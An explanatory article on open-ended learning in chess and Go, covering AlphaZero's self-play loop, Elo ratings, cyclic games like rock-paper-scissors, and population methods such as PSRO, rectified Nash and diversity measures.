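# Open-ended learning in chess and Go: how algorithms generate new agents and new objectives

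## What open-ended learning means, and how self-play works

Open-ended learning is machine learning in which training keeps producing new objectives instead of optimising a single fixed one. Some of its best-known successes came in chess and Go. The rules of both games and the goal of winning stay the same throughout training, but the opponent changes. A program that learns by self-play trains on games against itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does, and nobody has to supply new training tasks.

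A chess program that already beats every other program and every person its makers can find needs new opponents to keep improving, because more practice against the old ones leaves nothing to correct. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) criticize research on learning in games for mostly training agents to tie or beat a fixed set of opponents and neglecting how to generate useful new ones.

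An *agent* is a trained player, usually a neural network with fixed weights (the numbers that determine its output), with or without a search program that helps it choose moves. An *objective* is the quantity that training tries to raise at a given moment, such as the agent's average score against one opponent. A *population* is a set of saved agents that play or train against one another. Chess and Go are *zero-sum* games, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss. If a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the two players' results always add up to zero.

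Balduzzi and colleagues write such a game as a function φ(v, w), which takes two agents and returns how well v does against w. Swapping the agents flips the sign. Holding w fixed leaves a function of v alone, which training can increase, so it can serve as an objective. Each agent therefore defines a possible objective for the others, and an algorithm that generates new agents also generates new objectives. Self-play is open-ended in the sense that it produces a series of objectives nobody wrote down beforehand and trains agents to master them, though people dispute whether the term should apply to a game with unchanging rules.

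### Origins and present state

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits the basic method to Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher whose checkers program of the 1950s improved by playing against a copy of itself. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, built TD-Gammon, a neural network that trained by playing backgammon against itself and played nearly as well as the best humans. A separate line of work, competitive coevolution, evolved populations of players against each other. Rosin and Belew (1997) tried it on small games, Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe, and kept a "hall of fame" of good players from earlier generations as extra opponents. In chess, the early self-play programs relied on hand-designed features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues,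 2017) mentions one called Meep, which started from random weights and later beat human international masters in 13 out of 15 games.

IBM's Deep Blue, a different kind of machine, had already beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, using very fast search and a handcrafted evaluation of positions. Go took until March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, 4–1. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had thought grandmaster-level Go was at least ten years off. In 2026 the best programs in both games are far stronger than any human, though not necessarily perfect. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) took steady progress in computer chess tournaments as a sign that engines had probably not reached optimal play. They also noted that most engines of the time, including Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero,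 had adopted neural networks under AlphaZero's influence.

### One turn of the AlphaZero loop

In 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from self-play alone. It starts with the rules of the game and a network with random weights, so it plays very badly at first. It then improves in small steps from one version to the next.

The network takes in a position and outputs p, a list of probabilities over the possible moves, and v, a number that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. The value of v ranges from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

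AlphaZero doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. In training the program ran 800 of these explorations, called simulations or visits, before every move. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree, taking at each step the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average of the evaluations that earlier simulations found after that move. U is a bonus for moves the search has neglected, and Zahavy and colleagues give it as

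U = C × P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried this particular move, and C is a factor that grows slowly as the search goes on. A move the network favours therefore gets tried early. The bonus shrinks as n rises, and from then on the move has to keep its place through Q, which depends on what actually turned up further down the tree. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search adds the result to the averages of all the moves that led there.

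After 800 simulations, the program counts how often it tried each move from the current position. It converts these counts into fractions, which form a second list of move probabilities, π. It picks a move according to π, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends with a result, z. AlphaZero adds noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, and in training it draws moves from π instead of always choosing the most probable one. Without any randomness, the program might play much the same game against itself every time.

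Then comes the learning. Every position in the finished game becomes an example with two right answers attached, the search's probabilities π and the final result z. The training procedure nudges the weights so as to reduce this quantity, the loss:

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p

The first part is the squared difference between the actual result z, from the perspective of the player to move, and the predicted result v. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, this part is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second part compares the search's move probabilities, π, with the network's, p. The notation πᵀ log p means the search's probability for each move times the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, summed over all moves. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so the minus sign makes the whole term positive, and it is smallest when p equals π. Silver and colleagues add a third term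 that penalises large weights, a standard guard against fitting the training games too closely.

Suppose there are three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search starts with the first move, finds a strong reply to it, and shifts towards the second, so that the 800 visits end up split 160, 560 and 80. Then π is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the second part of the loss is about 1.18. If the network's probabilities had matched π, it would have been about 0.80, the lowest possible value for this π. Training moves the network's probabilities closer to π, so next time the network will give the second move a higher probability without needing hundreds of visits to find it.

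Copying its own search improves the program because the search plays much better than the network does alone. The clearest figures come from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, which learned only Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated the trained network at 3,055 points when it played its most probable move without looking ahead, and at 5,185 with search. The gap is 2,130 points, on a scale where a 200-point lead already means winning about three games in four. Training on π therefore teaches the network to play more like a stronger player, and as the network improves, the next search starts from better guesses and gets stronger too. The result z is the only part of the loop that the network's errors can't distort, because it comes from the rules. If the search and the network both overrate a lost position, the lost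 games will eventually correct them, provided such positions come up in self-play.

The same step that improves the agent also improves its opponent, because they share one network. A trick that won earlier games stops working once the network learns the defence, so the agent has to find another. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe how each version is a little stronger and plays slightly better games, which then train a more accurate network. A new version of AlphaGo Zero had to win 55% of its games in a test match against the best version so far before it took over generating training games. AlphaZero dropped the test and continually updated a single network. In chess, it played 44 million training games in nine hours and overtook Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, after about four. In a final 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the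 rest.

### Elo, and why a weak opponent teaches nothing

An agent that plays against itself scores 50% on average throughout training, even if it starts by playing at random and ends as the best player in the world. Because this score doesn't measure progress, researchers rate successive versions against one another and against outside programs, using the Elo scale from chess.

Elo gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two numbers. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the first player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

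E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so the stronger player should score about 64%. The official table of the world chess federation, FIDE (2023), has the same figure. Only rating differences within one pool of players are meaningful, so AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 can't be meaningfully compared with a human chess rating.

Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* checked the formula against about 2.1 million human games and nearly 100,000 games between engines. The formula was largely accurate for humans, though lower-rated players did somewhat better than predicted. Lower-rated engines did worse than predicted. The formula also doesn't account for how often players draw, and equally rated engines drew between 46% and 84% of their games.

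The shape of the curve explains why self-play suits these games. If one of two equal players improves by 10 points, its expected score rises by about 1.4 percentage points, a small gain that is visible over many games. If a player who is already 800 points ahead improves by the same amount, its expected score rises from 99% by about 0.05 of a percentage point, some 26 times less. That player wins nearly every game whether it plays well or badly, so the results hardly distinguish good moves from bad ones. Balduzzi and colleagues note that the gradient, which determines how a learning algorithm changes the weights and by how much, is practically zero against a much weaker opponent.

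Human grandmasters face a version of this problem. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a grandmaster rated 2650 playing someone rated 1900. The grandmaster's expected score is 100%, so winning doesn't change their rating.

The Elo curve is symmetric, so a much stronger opponent is no more useful for learning than a much weaker one. A beginner who loses every game to a world champion gets the same result whether they play well or badly. A small change in skill affects the expected result most when the players are equally strong, where the curve is steepest, and self-play automatically keeps them evenly matched.

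### Rock, paper, scissors

All of this assumes that agents can be ranked by strength. A game, or a set of agents, is *transitive* if A beating B and B beating C guarantees that A beats C. Elo assumes transitivity, since it gives each agent one number and the agent with the higher number is always the favourite. Self-play relies on it too. The agent only learns to beat its latest version, and the hope is that it then also beats all the earlier ones.

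Rock-paper-scissors is the standard case where the hope fails. Treat each of the three choices as an agent that always plays the same thing. Their *payoff matrix*, the table of every agent's result against every other, looks like this, with each row giving the results of the agent named at its left:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
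| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The three agents form a *cycle*, a ring in which each one beats the next. If self-play starts with rock, training against rock produces paper, training against paper produces scissors, and training against scissors produces rock again. The new agent wins every game against the old one in each round, but after three rounds self-play is back where it started. It will repeat the same cycle for as long as training continues.

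The training signal doesn't reveal this cycling, because each round looks like progress. Elo ratings don't reveal it either. As Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even contest between paper and rock, even though paper always wins. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) concludes more generally that in purely cyclic games, whatever an agent gains against one opponent it loses against others, so improving a single agent achieves nothing.

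In game theory, a *best response* is the agent that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Against someone who plays rock half the time, paper 30% of the time and scissors 20%, rock loses an average of 0.1 points a game, scissors loses 0.2, and paper gains 0.3, because it beats rock in half the games and loses to scissors in a fifth. Paper is therefore the best response. A mixture's *exploitability* is the best response's average score against it minus the value of the game. The value here is zero, so this mixture's exploitability is 0.3 points.

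The second idea is the *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a symmetric zero-sum game like this one, the equilibrium strategy is a mixture that no opponent beats on average. For rock-paper-scissors, it is to play each choice a third of the time. Every column of the table adds up to zero, so rock, paper, scissors and any combination of them break even against this mixture. The best strategy is this mixture rather than any single choice, and self-play that keeps only its latest agent misses it.

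Cycles can occur among chess and Go agents, although they typically show up in games where players move simultaneously or hold hidden cards. In principle, each game has a perfect agent that no opponent could beat on average over games with both colours. But real agents are imperfect and can be wrong in different ways, which is enough for a cycle to form. Balduzzi and colleagues show one among three Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that used only its position evaluator beat a version that used only its move predictor in 70% of games. The move-predictor version beat an older program, Zen, in every game, and Zen beat the evaluator version in 60% of games. Elo ratings, fitted to a wider set of results that included these, gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

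That seemed not to matter much in AlphaGo Zero's training. Silver and colleagues report that learning went smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier work had led people to expect. Their evidence is a rising Elo curve, though, which shows only that later versions did better overall. Elo gives each agent a single number, so it can't show whether a late version loses to a particular early one, or to a kind of opponent that never appeared in training.

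An obvious precaution is to keep old agents. The first AlphaGo trained against a pool of its past versions, and Zhang and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to illustrate a more careful scheme, which keeps every agent and searches for a best response to the Nash equilibrium of the whole collection. The first two steps are the same as before, from rock to paper and from paper to scissors. At the third step, the collection contains all three and its equilibrium plays each a third of the time, so returning to rock no longer gains anything.

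## Theory: how a population supplies its own objectives

A training program that keeps its old agents needs a rule for choosing which of them the next agent should play. Playing only the newest can make training cycle through the same strategies, and playing all of them equally uses many games on opponents the new agent can no longer learn from. In a 2019 paper, Balduzzi and colleagues, then at DeepMind, formulated this choice as a mathematical problem. They worked out what it means for a population to improve when no single member is best, and which opponents produce that improvement.

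### Every agent is an objective

In this model, φ(v, w) is agent v's result against agent w, and φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). For chess or Go, φ can be P − ½, where P is the probability that v beats w, counting a draw as half a win. An agent that scores 70% against another then gets 0.2. φ can also be the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). The function depends on the agents as well as the rules, so chess between small networks and chess between large networks are different games in this sense.

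Each agent, old or new, can serve as an objective for the others, so a population of ten supplies ten objectives, plus every weighted mixture of them. The theory otherwise requires only an *oracle*, a training procedure that takes an agent and an objective and returns an agent that scores higher on that objective, if it can find one. The oracle can be gradient ascent, an evolutionary algorithm or reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error).

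So a population never runs out of objectives, but many of them lead to an agent that is weak or that duplicates an existing one.

### Splitting a game in two

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game, with both terms defined more strictly here than elsewhere. In a transitive game, each agent has a rating f, and the result is exactly the difference between the two agents' ratings: φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). In a cyclic game, each agent's results average to zero over all opponents, so wins against some come with losses against others.

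The proof uses each agent's average result against all agents as its rating. Subtracting the rating differences from the actual results leaves a remainder that averages zero for every agent, which makes it cyclic.

McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, use a small game that splits neatly. They add a fourth choice to rock-paper-scissors, here called X, which beats each of the other three by 0.4:

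| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| **X** | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |

Rock, paper and scissors each average −0.1 across their rows, and X averages +0.3. The transitive part therefore makes the first three equal and puts X 0.4 ahead of each. Subtracting it leaves ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with X drawing against everything.

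The split between transitive and cyclic parts depends on which agents are included and how heavily each is weighted, because the ratings are averages over all of them. It also depends on the scale used for φ. Agents that follow the Elo formula exactly form a purely transitive game when φ is the log-odds, but not when φ is P − ½, because the Elo curve flattens at both ends. The calculation can therefore produce a cyclic part even when no agent loses on average to a lower-rated one.

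### The gamescape

Each row of a payoff matrix lists one agent's results against the whole population. A player who picks an agent at random before each game gets, on average, a weighted mixture of rows. The *gamescape* is the set of all such mixtures. For rock-paper-scissors, the three rows are the corners of a triangle, and the gamescape is the triangle with its interior. The equal mixture is at the centre and scores zero against everything.

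If the agents in a transitive game differ only in their ratings, the gamescape is a line, and the only way to improve is to move further along it. Cycles add dimensions. For example, if nine agents form a ring in which each beats the next and all other pairs draw, the gamescape has eight dimensions. Adding a copy of an existing agent, such as a second scissors in rock-paper-scissors, enlarges the payoff matrix but leaves the gamescape the same triangle.

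A measured gamescape covers only the agents someone has trained. The gamescape that ultimately matters covers every possible agent, and nobody can compute it for neural networks. If the population contains only rock and paper, for instance, the measured gamescape makes paper look like the better player, and nothing in the payoff matrix shows that scissors is possible.

In a cyclic game, it makes little sense to ask how strong an individual agent is. Balduzzi and colleagues compare populations instead. Each side picks the best mixture of its own agents, and the average result is the *relative population performance*:

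performance(A, B) = Σ pᵢ qⱼ φ(aᵢ, bⱼ)

where p and q are the two sides' equilibrium mixtures, and the sum runs over all pairs of an agent from A and an agent from B. Take ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with all three choices as B. If A has only rock, it scores −1, because B replies with paper. If A has rock and paper, its best plan is to play rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, which limits the loss to −1/3. With all three choices, A scores 0. The population has improved at each step, although no choice is better than any other.

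When the agents can be ranked, this measure compares the best agent on each side. If one population can reproduce every mixture available to another, it is guaranteed to do at least as well against any third population. An agent that learns to beat the latest opponent may lose to an earlier one, but adding agents to a population never makes it worse by this measure. The paper therefore makes growing the gamescape the goal of learning.

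### Effective diversity

Two populations can tie under this measure and still differ a great deal. If we multiply every entry of the rock-paper-scissors matrix by e², where e is between 0 and 1, the columns still add up to zero, so the Nash equilibrium is still the equal mixture. When e is small, though, paper beats rock only slightly more often than it loses. A population with e = 0.1 and one with e = 1 therefore tie when both play their equilibrium, but the second can beat an opponent who always plays rock by a much larger margin.

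*Effective diversity* captures the difference. It adds up the wins among the agents in the population's equilibrium and counts losses as zero:

diversity = Σ pᵢ pⱼ max(φ(i, j), 0)

In the example, three pairings are wins. Each is worth e² and occurs with weight 1/3 × 1/3, so the total is e²/3. That is 1/3 when e is 1, and 1/300 when e is 0.1.

Agents outside the equilibrium contribute nothing to effective diversity, so a population doesn't count as diverse just because its agents lose in many unusual ways. But effective diversity can't be the sole measure of progress, because it can fall when a population gets stronger. If an agent X that beats all the others joins rock, paper and scissors, the equilibrium consists of X alone, and effective diversity drops from 1/3 to 0.

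### Four ways to choose an opponent

The simplest method is to train against one fixed opponent. In a transitive game this is enough, because the opponent's rating is constant and anything that raises the agent's own rating raises its score. However, if results follow the Elo curve, the learning signal fades once the agent is far ahead. If the game has cycles, even an oracle that always finds the exact best response doesn't help. In the game with X, if training starts with rock as the fixed opponent, the oracle finds paper and then has no further improvement to find.

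Self-play cycles through rock, paper and scissors and never finds X, because X scores only 0.4 against each of them, while the winning reply scores 1.

The third method trains against the Nash equilibrium of the population. Each round, the program plays the agents against one another to fill in the payoff matrix, computes the equilibrium mixture, trains a new agent against opponents drawn from it, and adds that agent to the population. Once the program has added paper and scissors, the equilibrium is an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors. X scores 0.4 against that mixture, so the program adds X, which nothing beats. If one agent beats all the others, the equilibrium consists of that agent alone, and the method becomes self-play.

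McMahan, Gordon and Blum had already published this method in 2003 as *double oracle*, for games small enough that a program can find exact best responses. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues replaced single choices with whole neural networks, and exact best responses with approximate ones from reinforcement learning. They called the result *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO (a "policy" is a way of playing). PSRO works with any rule for weighting the opponents. Putting all the weight on the newest agent gives self-play, spreading it equally over past agents gives an older method called fictitious play, and weighting them by the equilibrium gives double oracle.

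Lanctot and colleagues worried that an agent that met only equilibrium opponents, as the equilibrium rule required, might play badly in situations those opponents never bring about, so they guaranteed every member of the population a minimum share of the training games. Researchers have since used PSRO well beyond board games. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) cites work on air combat between drones and on finding prompts that make language models misbehave. In chess, Zahavy and colleagues used PSRO to pair up agents.

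Responding to the population's equilibrium makes progress because no mixture of existing agents can beat that equilibrium. A new agent that does beat it can't be a mixture of the old ones, so it must enlarge the gamescape.

However, the method stops once the population contains an equilibrium of the whole game. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which each agent is a point in a disc. An agent beats those up to half a turn ahead of it around the disc, and its winning margin grows with both agents' distance from the centre. An agent at the centre draws with everyone. Three evenly spaced agents near the centre form a weak version of rock-paper-scissors, and an equal mixture of them also draws with everyone. Training ends there because no opponent can beat this mixture, even though most of the disc is unexplored.

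Whether this counts as a failure depends on the goal. If the goal is a mixture that nobody can beat, it has already been met. Balduzzi and colleagues want a population that has discovered all the strategies in a game and can take full advantage of weaker opponents. They point out that if players could force a draw whenever they liked, finding an equilibrium would be trivial, but the game might still be full of strategies worth learning.

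Their own method, the *rectified* Nash response, continues past this point. ("Rectifying" a number means replacing it with zero if it is negative.) The program computes the equilibrium as before, then trains each agent in it separately, but only against the agents it beats or ties, in proportion to their shares of the equilibrium. Rock practises against scissors, scissors against paper, and paper against rock. In the disc game, this pushes all three outwards, so their wins become more decisive. The sum of the agents' objectives is the population's effective diversity. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that if every agent has its own peculiar weakness, the population may fill up with specialists that can each exploit only one opponent.

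### Why not train on weaknesses?

In rock-paper-scissors, agents lose some of their distinctiveness if they train against opponents that beat them, so they practise instead against opponents they already beat. This seems odd because most human players study their losses.

Rock loses to paper, and the remedy is to play more like scissors. Suppose rock switches to scissors in 10% of its games, and likewise paper switches to rock and scissors switches to paper in 10% of theirs. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. When the new rock plays the new scissors, 81% of games are still rock against scissors, which adds 0.81 to the new rock's average score. In 9% of games rock loses to paper, which subtracts 0.09. Another 9% are draws between scissors and scissors, and in the last 1% scissors beats paper, which adds 0.01. The new rock's average score is 0.73, down from 1.

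All three agents have moved towards the centre of the triangle, and effective diversity has fallen from 0.33 to 0.24. The gamescape shrinks if these agents replace the old ones. If the program keeps the old agents too, the new ones don't enlarge it.

Larger experiments have had mixed results. In *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021) note that overcoming weaknesses mattered more than amplifying strengths for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. They add that weak agents may have a rare skill or lead to stronger agents later. The two findings needn't conflict. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent can fix a weakness only by giving up some of its strength, but a chess agent that keeps falling into the same opening trap could learn to avoid it and play everything else as well as before.

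### The experiments: coins and customers

Balduzzi and colleagues tested their methods on two games in which cycles are very common. They trained no chess or Go agents, but mention both games as examples that fit their model and as cases where self-play had already worked.

In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins the most areas wins the game. Cycles are easy to find. A 5–5–0 split beats 4–3–3 by taking the first two areas, 4–3–3 beats 6–2–2 by taking the last two, and 6–2–2 beats 5–5–0 by taking the first and third. The oracle was a reinforcement learning method, and the experiment covered 1,000 games.

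The other game, Differentiable Lotto, has nine customers at random points in a square. Each agent chooses locations for several servers and divides one unit of resources among them. Customers go mostly to the nearest servers, and an agent's result depends on how much more business it attracts than its opponent. The servers' average distance from their common centre is fixed, so an agent can't put them all in one place. Because results change smoothly as the servers move, the researchers could use ordinary gradient ascent as the oracle. The experiment covered 500 games.

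In both games, and across a wide range of training budgets, the rectified method produced a stronger population than self-play, the ordinary Nash response, or training against an equal mixture of all past agents. The last two performed about equally well, and self-play performed worst. In Lotto, the rectified method was also the only one whose gamescape grew at every step.

Self-play did worse partly because the researchers compared its single final agent with whole populations. When they kept all the agents it had produced, it was still last in Lotto, though by less, and in Blotto it slightly outperformed both the Nash response and the equal mixture. In Blotto, at least, keeping the old agents seems to have mattered more than training against a well-chosen mixture of them, except in the rectified version.

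The evidence has other limits. The training budget counted calls to the oracle but not the games needed to fill in the payoff matrix. A population of 100 agents has 4,950 pairings, and in chess each could take many games to measure. The paper also compares the methods' populations with one another but doesn't report how far any of them was from an exact equilibrium, which would have been easy to compute because there are only 66 ways to divide ten coins among three areas.

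### Rectified Nash can stop too early

McAleer and colleagues devised the game with X to show that the rectified method can miss the best agent. Starting from rock, the method adds paper and then scissors, as the ordinary Nash response does. At the third step, the equilibrium is an equal mixture of the three, and each agent trains against those it beats or ties. Rock therefore trains against an even mix of rock and scissors. Rock scores 0.5 against this mix and X scores 0.4, so the best response is rock, which the population already has. Paper and scissors are likewise their own best responses, so training ends without adding X.

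The counterexample depends on which version of the rule is used. McAleer and colleagues follow the 2019 paper's description in words, where an agent's current results determine its opponents. The formula in that paper's pseudocode differs slightly, keeping every opponent in the mixture and counting the new agent's losses as zero. Under this formula, X scores 0.4 and rock scores 1/3, so training finds X. But if X won by 0.3 instead of 0.4, training would miss it under both versions, so the objection still holds.

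The objection also applies under the 2019 paper's own measure of population performance, which the method was designed to improve. Rock, paper and scissors score −0.4 on that measure against a population that includes X.

McAleer and colleagues found the same problem in other games. The rectified method rarely came close to an equilibrium in randomly generated games with 60 choices each, and it never reached low exploitability in Leduc poker, a simplified game with a six-card deck.

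Their alternative, Pipeline PSRO, returns to the ordinary Nash response and is designed to compute it faster. Standard PSRO trains one agent at a time, and each new network may have to relearn the basics. The pipeline trains several agents at once, arranged in levels. The lowest trains against the equilibrium of the finished agents, and each one above it trains against the equilibrium of the finished agents and the unfinished ones below it. When the lowest agent stops improving, its weights are frozen, the next agent takes its place already partly trained, and a new agent starts at the top. With exact best responses, this always reaches an equilibrium. In Leduc poker, it reached a given level of exploitability almost twice as fast as a simpler parallel version. In Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, it won 71% of its games against existing programs.

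More recent work tries to make PSRO more efficient in other ways. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) gives each new agent the weight in the mixture that it would have had if it had been there from the start. One existing method, which adjusts the agents' weights continually as they play, instead resets all the weights to be equal whenever the population grows, and so discards what it has learned about the old agents. The new agent's weight can be calculated without replaying any games, because a strategy's total score against all past opponents equals its score against their average times the number of rounds.

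If two old agents have weights of 2 and 1 and the newcomer would have earned a weight of 3, the three agents' shares become 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. A reset would give each agent 1/3. In tests on poker and other games, relying on the full history tended to put too much weight on a few agents, and a version that discounted the history did better.

Others try to use fewer games or less training. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) removes game simulation from the procedure, *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to learn from fewer games, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has language models write the agents as computer programs.

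### Better measures of diversity

Rectified Nash is one way of rewarding agents for being different, and several groups have looked for a better one. Perez Nieves and colleagues propose a measure called expected cardinality. Imagine picking a random group of agents by a rule that makes two agents with similar results unlikely to appear together. The average size of the group is the measure of diversity. If M is the payoff matrix, it equals

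Tr(I − (MMᵀ + I)⁻¹)

where I is the identity matrix, Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. An agent that plays rock 99% of the time and one that plays it 98% of the time are different, but having both adds very little. During training, each new agent gets its usual score plus a bonus for how much it would raise this number.

The game with X brings out the contrast with effective diversity. The last column gives *population exploitability*, which is how much the best possible opponent gains against the population's safest mixture:

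| Population | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, X | 0 | 2.15 | 0 |

When X joins, expected cardinality rises, whereas effective diversity falls to zero. Perez Nieves and colleagues tested their method on payoff tables from 28 existing games, including tables of AlphaStar and AlphaGo agents. It did at least as well as earlier forms of PSRO and came close to zero exploitability in almost all of the games. For AlphaStar, it needed fewer than 50 of the 888 agents. The method only selected and mixed agents already in the tables, so these results don't show that the diversity bonus would help train new Go networks.

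In *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) distinguish *response diversity*, which concerns an agent's results against various opponents, from *behavioural diversity*, which concerns the situations it gets into and what it does there. A small change in behaviour, such as one wrong turn in a maze, can completely change the result. They reward both kinds of diversity. For response diversity, the bonus is the distance from the new agent's row of results to the nearest point of the existing gamescape. The agent's objective therefore includes playing differently as well as winning. In a football video game, their agents had the largest goal difference of the methods they compared.

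However, rewarding unusual results can favour useless agents. If an agent resigns every game on the first move, its row of straight losses may well lie outside the gamescape and enlarge it, but the population is exactly as easy to beat as before. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that a larger measured gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower population exploitability. This doesn't contradict the guarantee in the 2019 paper, which concerns populations that can reproduce each other's mixtures against every possible opponent. A measured gamescape contains results against only the opponents in the table.

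Yao and colleagues therefore reward an agent for behaving differently from every mixture of the existing agents, regardless of its results. They prove that when this reward can no longer produce anything new, the population contains an equilibrium of the whole game. In Goofspiel, a card game with simultaneous bids, their agents won about 58% of games against ordinary PSRO, 63% against Pipeline PSRO and 64% against rectified PSRO.

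A method can also aim for low exploitability directly, without seeking diversity. In the table above, adding scissors to rock and paper leaves population exploitability at 0.4. The Nash response adds it anyway, because the equilibrium of rock and paper is paper alone, and scissors is the best reply to paper. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, train several candidates against different mixtures, estimate how exploitable the population would be with each one added, and keep the candidate with the lowest estimate. If one of those mixtures played rock 30% to 40% of the time and paper otherwise, the best reply would be X, so the method would add X straight away and never need scissors. They report that the method reaches lower exploitability than earlier forms of PSRO after fewer additions. Each addition takes more computation,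 though, because most of the candidates go unused.

They also prove a limit on any method that chooses opponents using only the current population's payoff matrix. For every such rule and every game size, there is a game where the rule either never finds an equilibrium or finds one only after adding every strategy. If that game has 100 strategies, the rule needs at least 99 rounds, even if the equilibrium uses just one strategy and a better-informed rule could find it in three. Chess and Go have far too many strategies to add them all. But the proof uses games constructed to defeat a particular rule. The number of agents a real game requires depends on how many agents of similar strength beat one another in cycles, which researchers estimate by sorting agents into layers called Nash clusters.

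## Proofs, simulations and game records: how common cycles are

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that agents of middling strength form many cycles, while the best and worst agents form very few. Plotted with strength as height and the amount of cycling as width, such a game has the shape of a spinning top.

Czarnecki and colleagues, then at DeepMind, expect this shape in games that people enjoy. Players want to improve with practice, which gives a game a strong transitive part. They also want a choice of styles, and styles that counter one another produce cycles. Stronger players depend less on style, so the shape narrows as skill rises. It also narrows at the bottom, among agents that try to lose, because very few of them lose to everyone else.

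The hypothesis would explain why self-play was enough for Go but not for StarCraft II, where AlphaStar trained against a league of agents. A program that begins with tree search, a suitable network or human games to imitate starts fairly high on the spinning top, where fewer cycles remain. But Czarnecki and colleagues assumed the hypothesis was true and inferred each project's starting height from how elaborate its training method was, rather than measuring it, so these cases illustrate the hypothesis but don't test it.

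### Why very long cycles exist

Cycles are easy to construct if the agents cooperate. Suppose three Go agents, called Rock, Paper and Scissors, each identify themselves by placing their first stone on one of three agreed points on their own side of the board. After one move each, both players can tell who they are facing. Scissors then resigns to Rock, Paper resigns to Scissors, and Rock resigns to Paper, so they form a cycle without needing any skill at Go.

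Czarnecki and colleagues turn this trick into a theorem. They call a game *n-bit communicative* if each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves before a win or a loss becomes impossible. With n bits, a player can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. Rock-paper-scissors is 0-bit communicative because each player's only move decides the game. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, which is enough to tell 47 agents apart.

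Now draw up a table of wins, draws and losses for 2ⁿ agents (rounded down to a whole number). Any pattern will do, as long as one side's win is the other's loss. The theorem guarantees that an n-bit communicative game contains agents that produce exactly those results against one another. The proof builds them:

1. Number the agents and write each number in binary.
2. Have each agent spell out its own number in its opening moves, and read the opponent's number from the opponent's moves.
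3. Give every agent a copy of the table, so that both players can look up who is supposed to win.
4. Every result is still possible at this point, so have the two agents play a sequence of moves, fixed in advance, that leads to the required one.

The table contains a cycle through every agent if each agent beats all those with lower numbers, except that the last agent loses to agent 1. The last agent beats the one before it, and so on down to agent 2, which beats agent 1, which beats the last agent.

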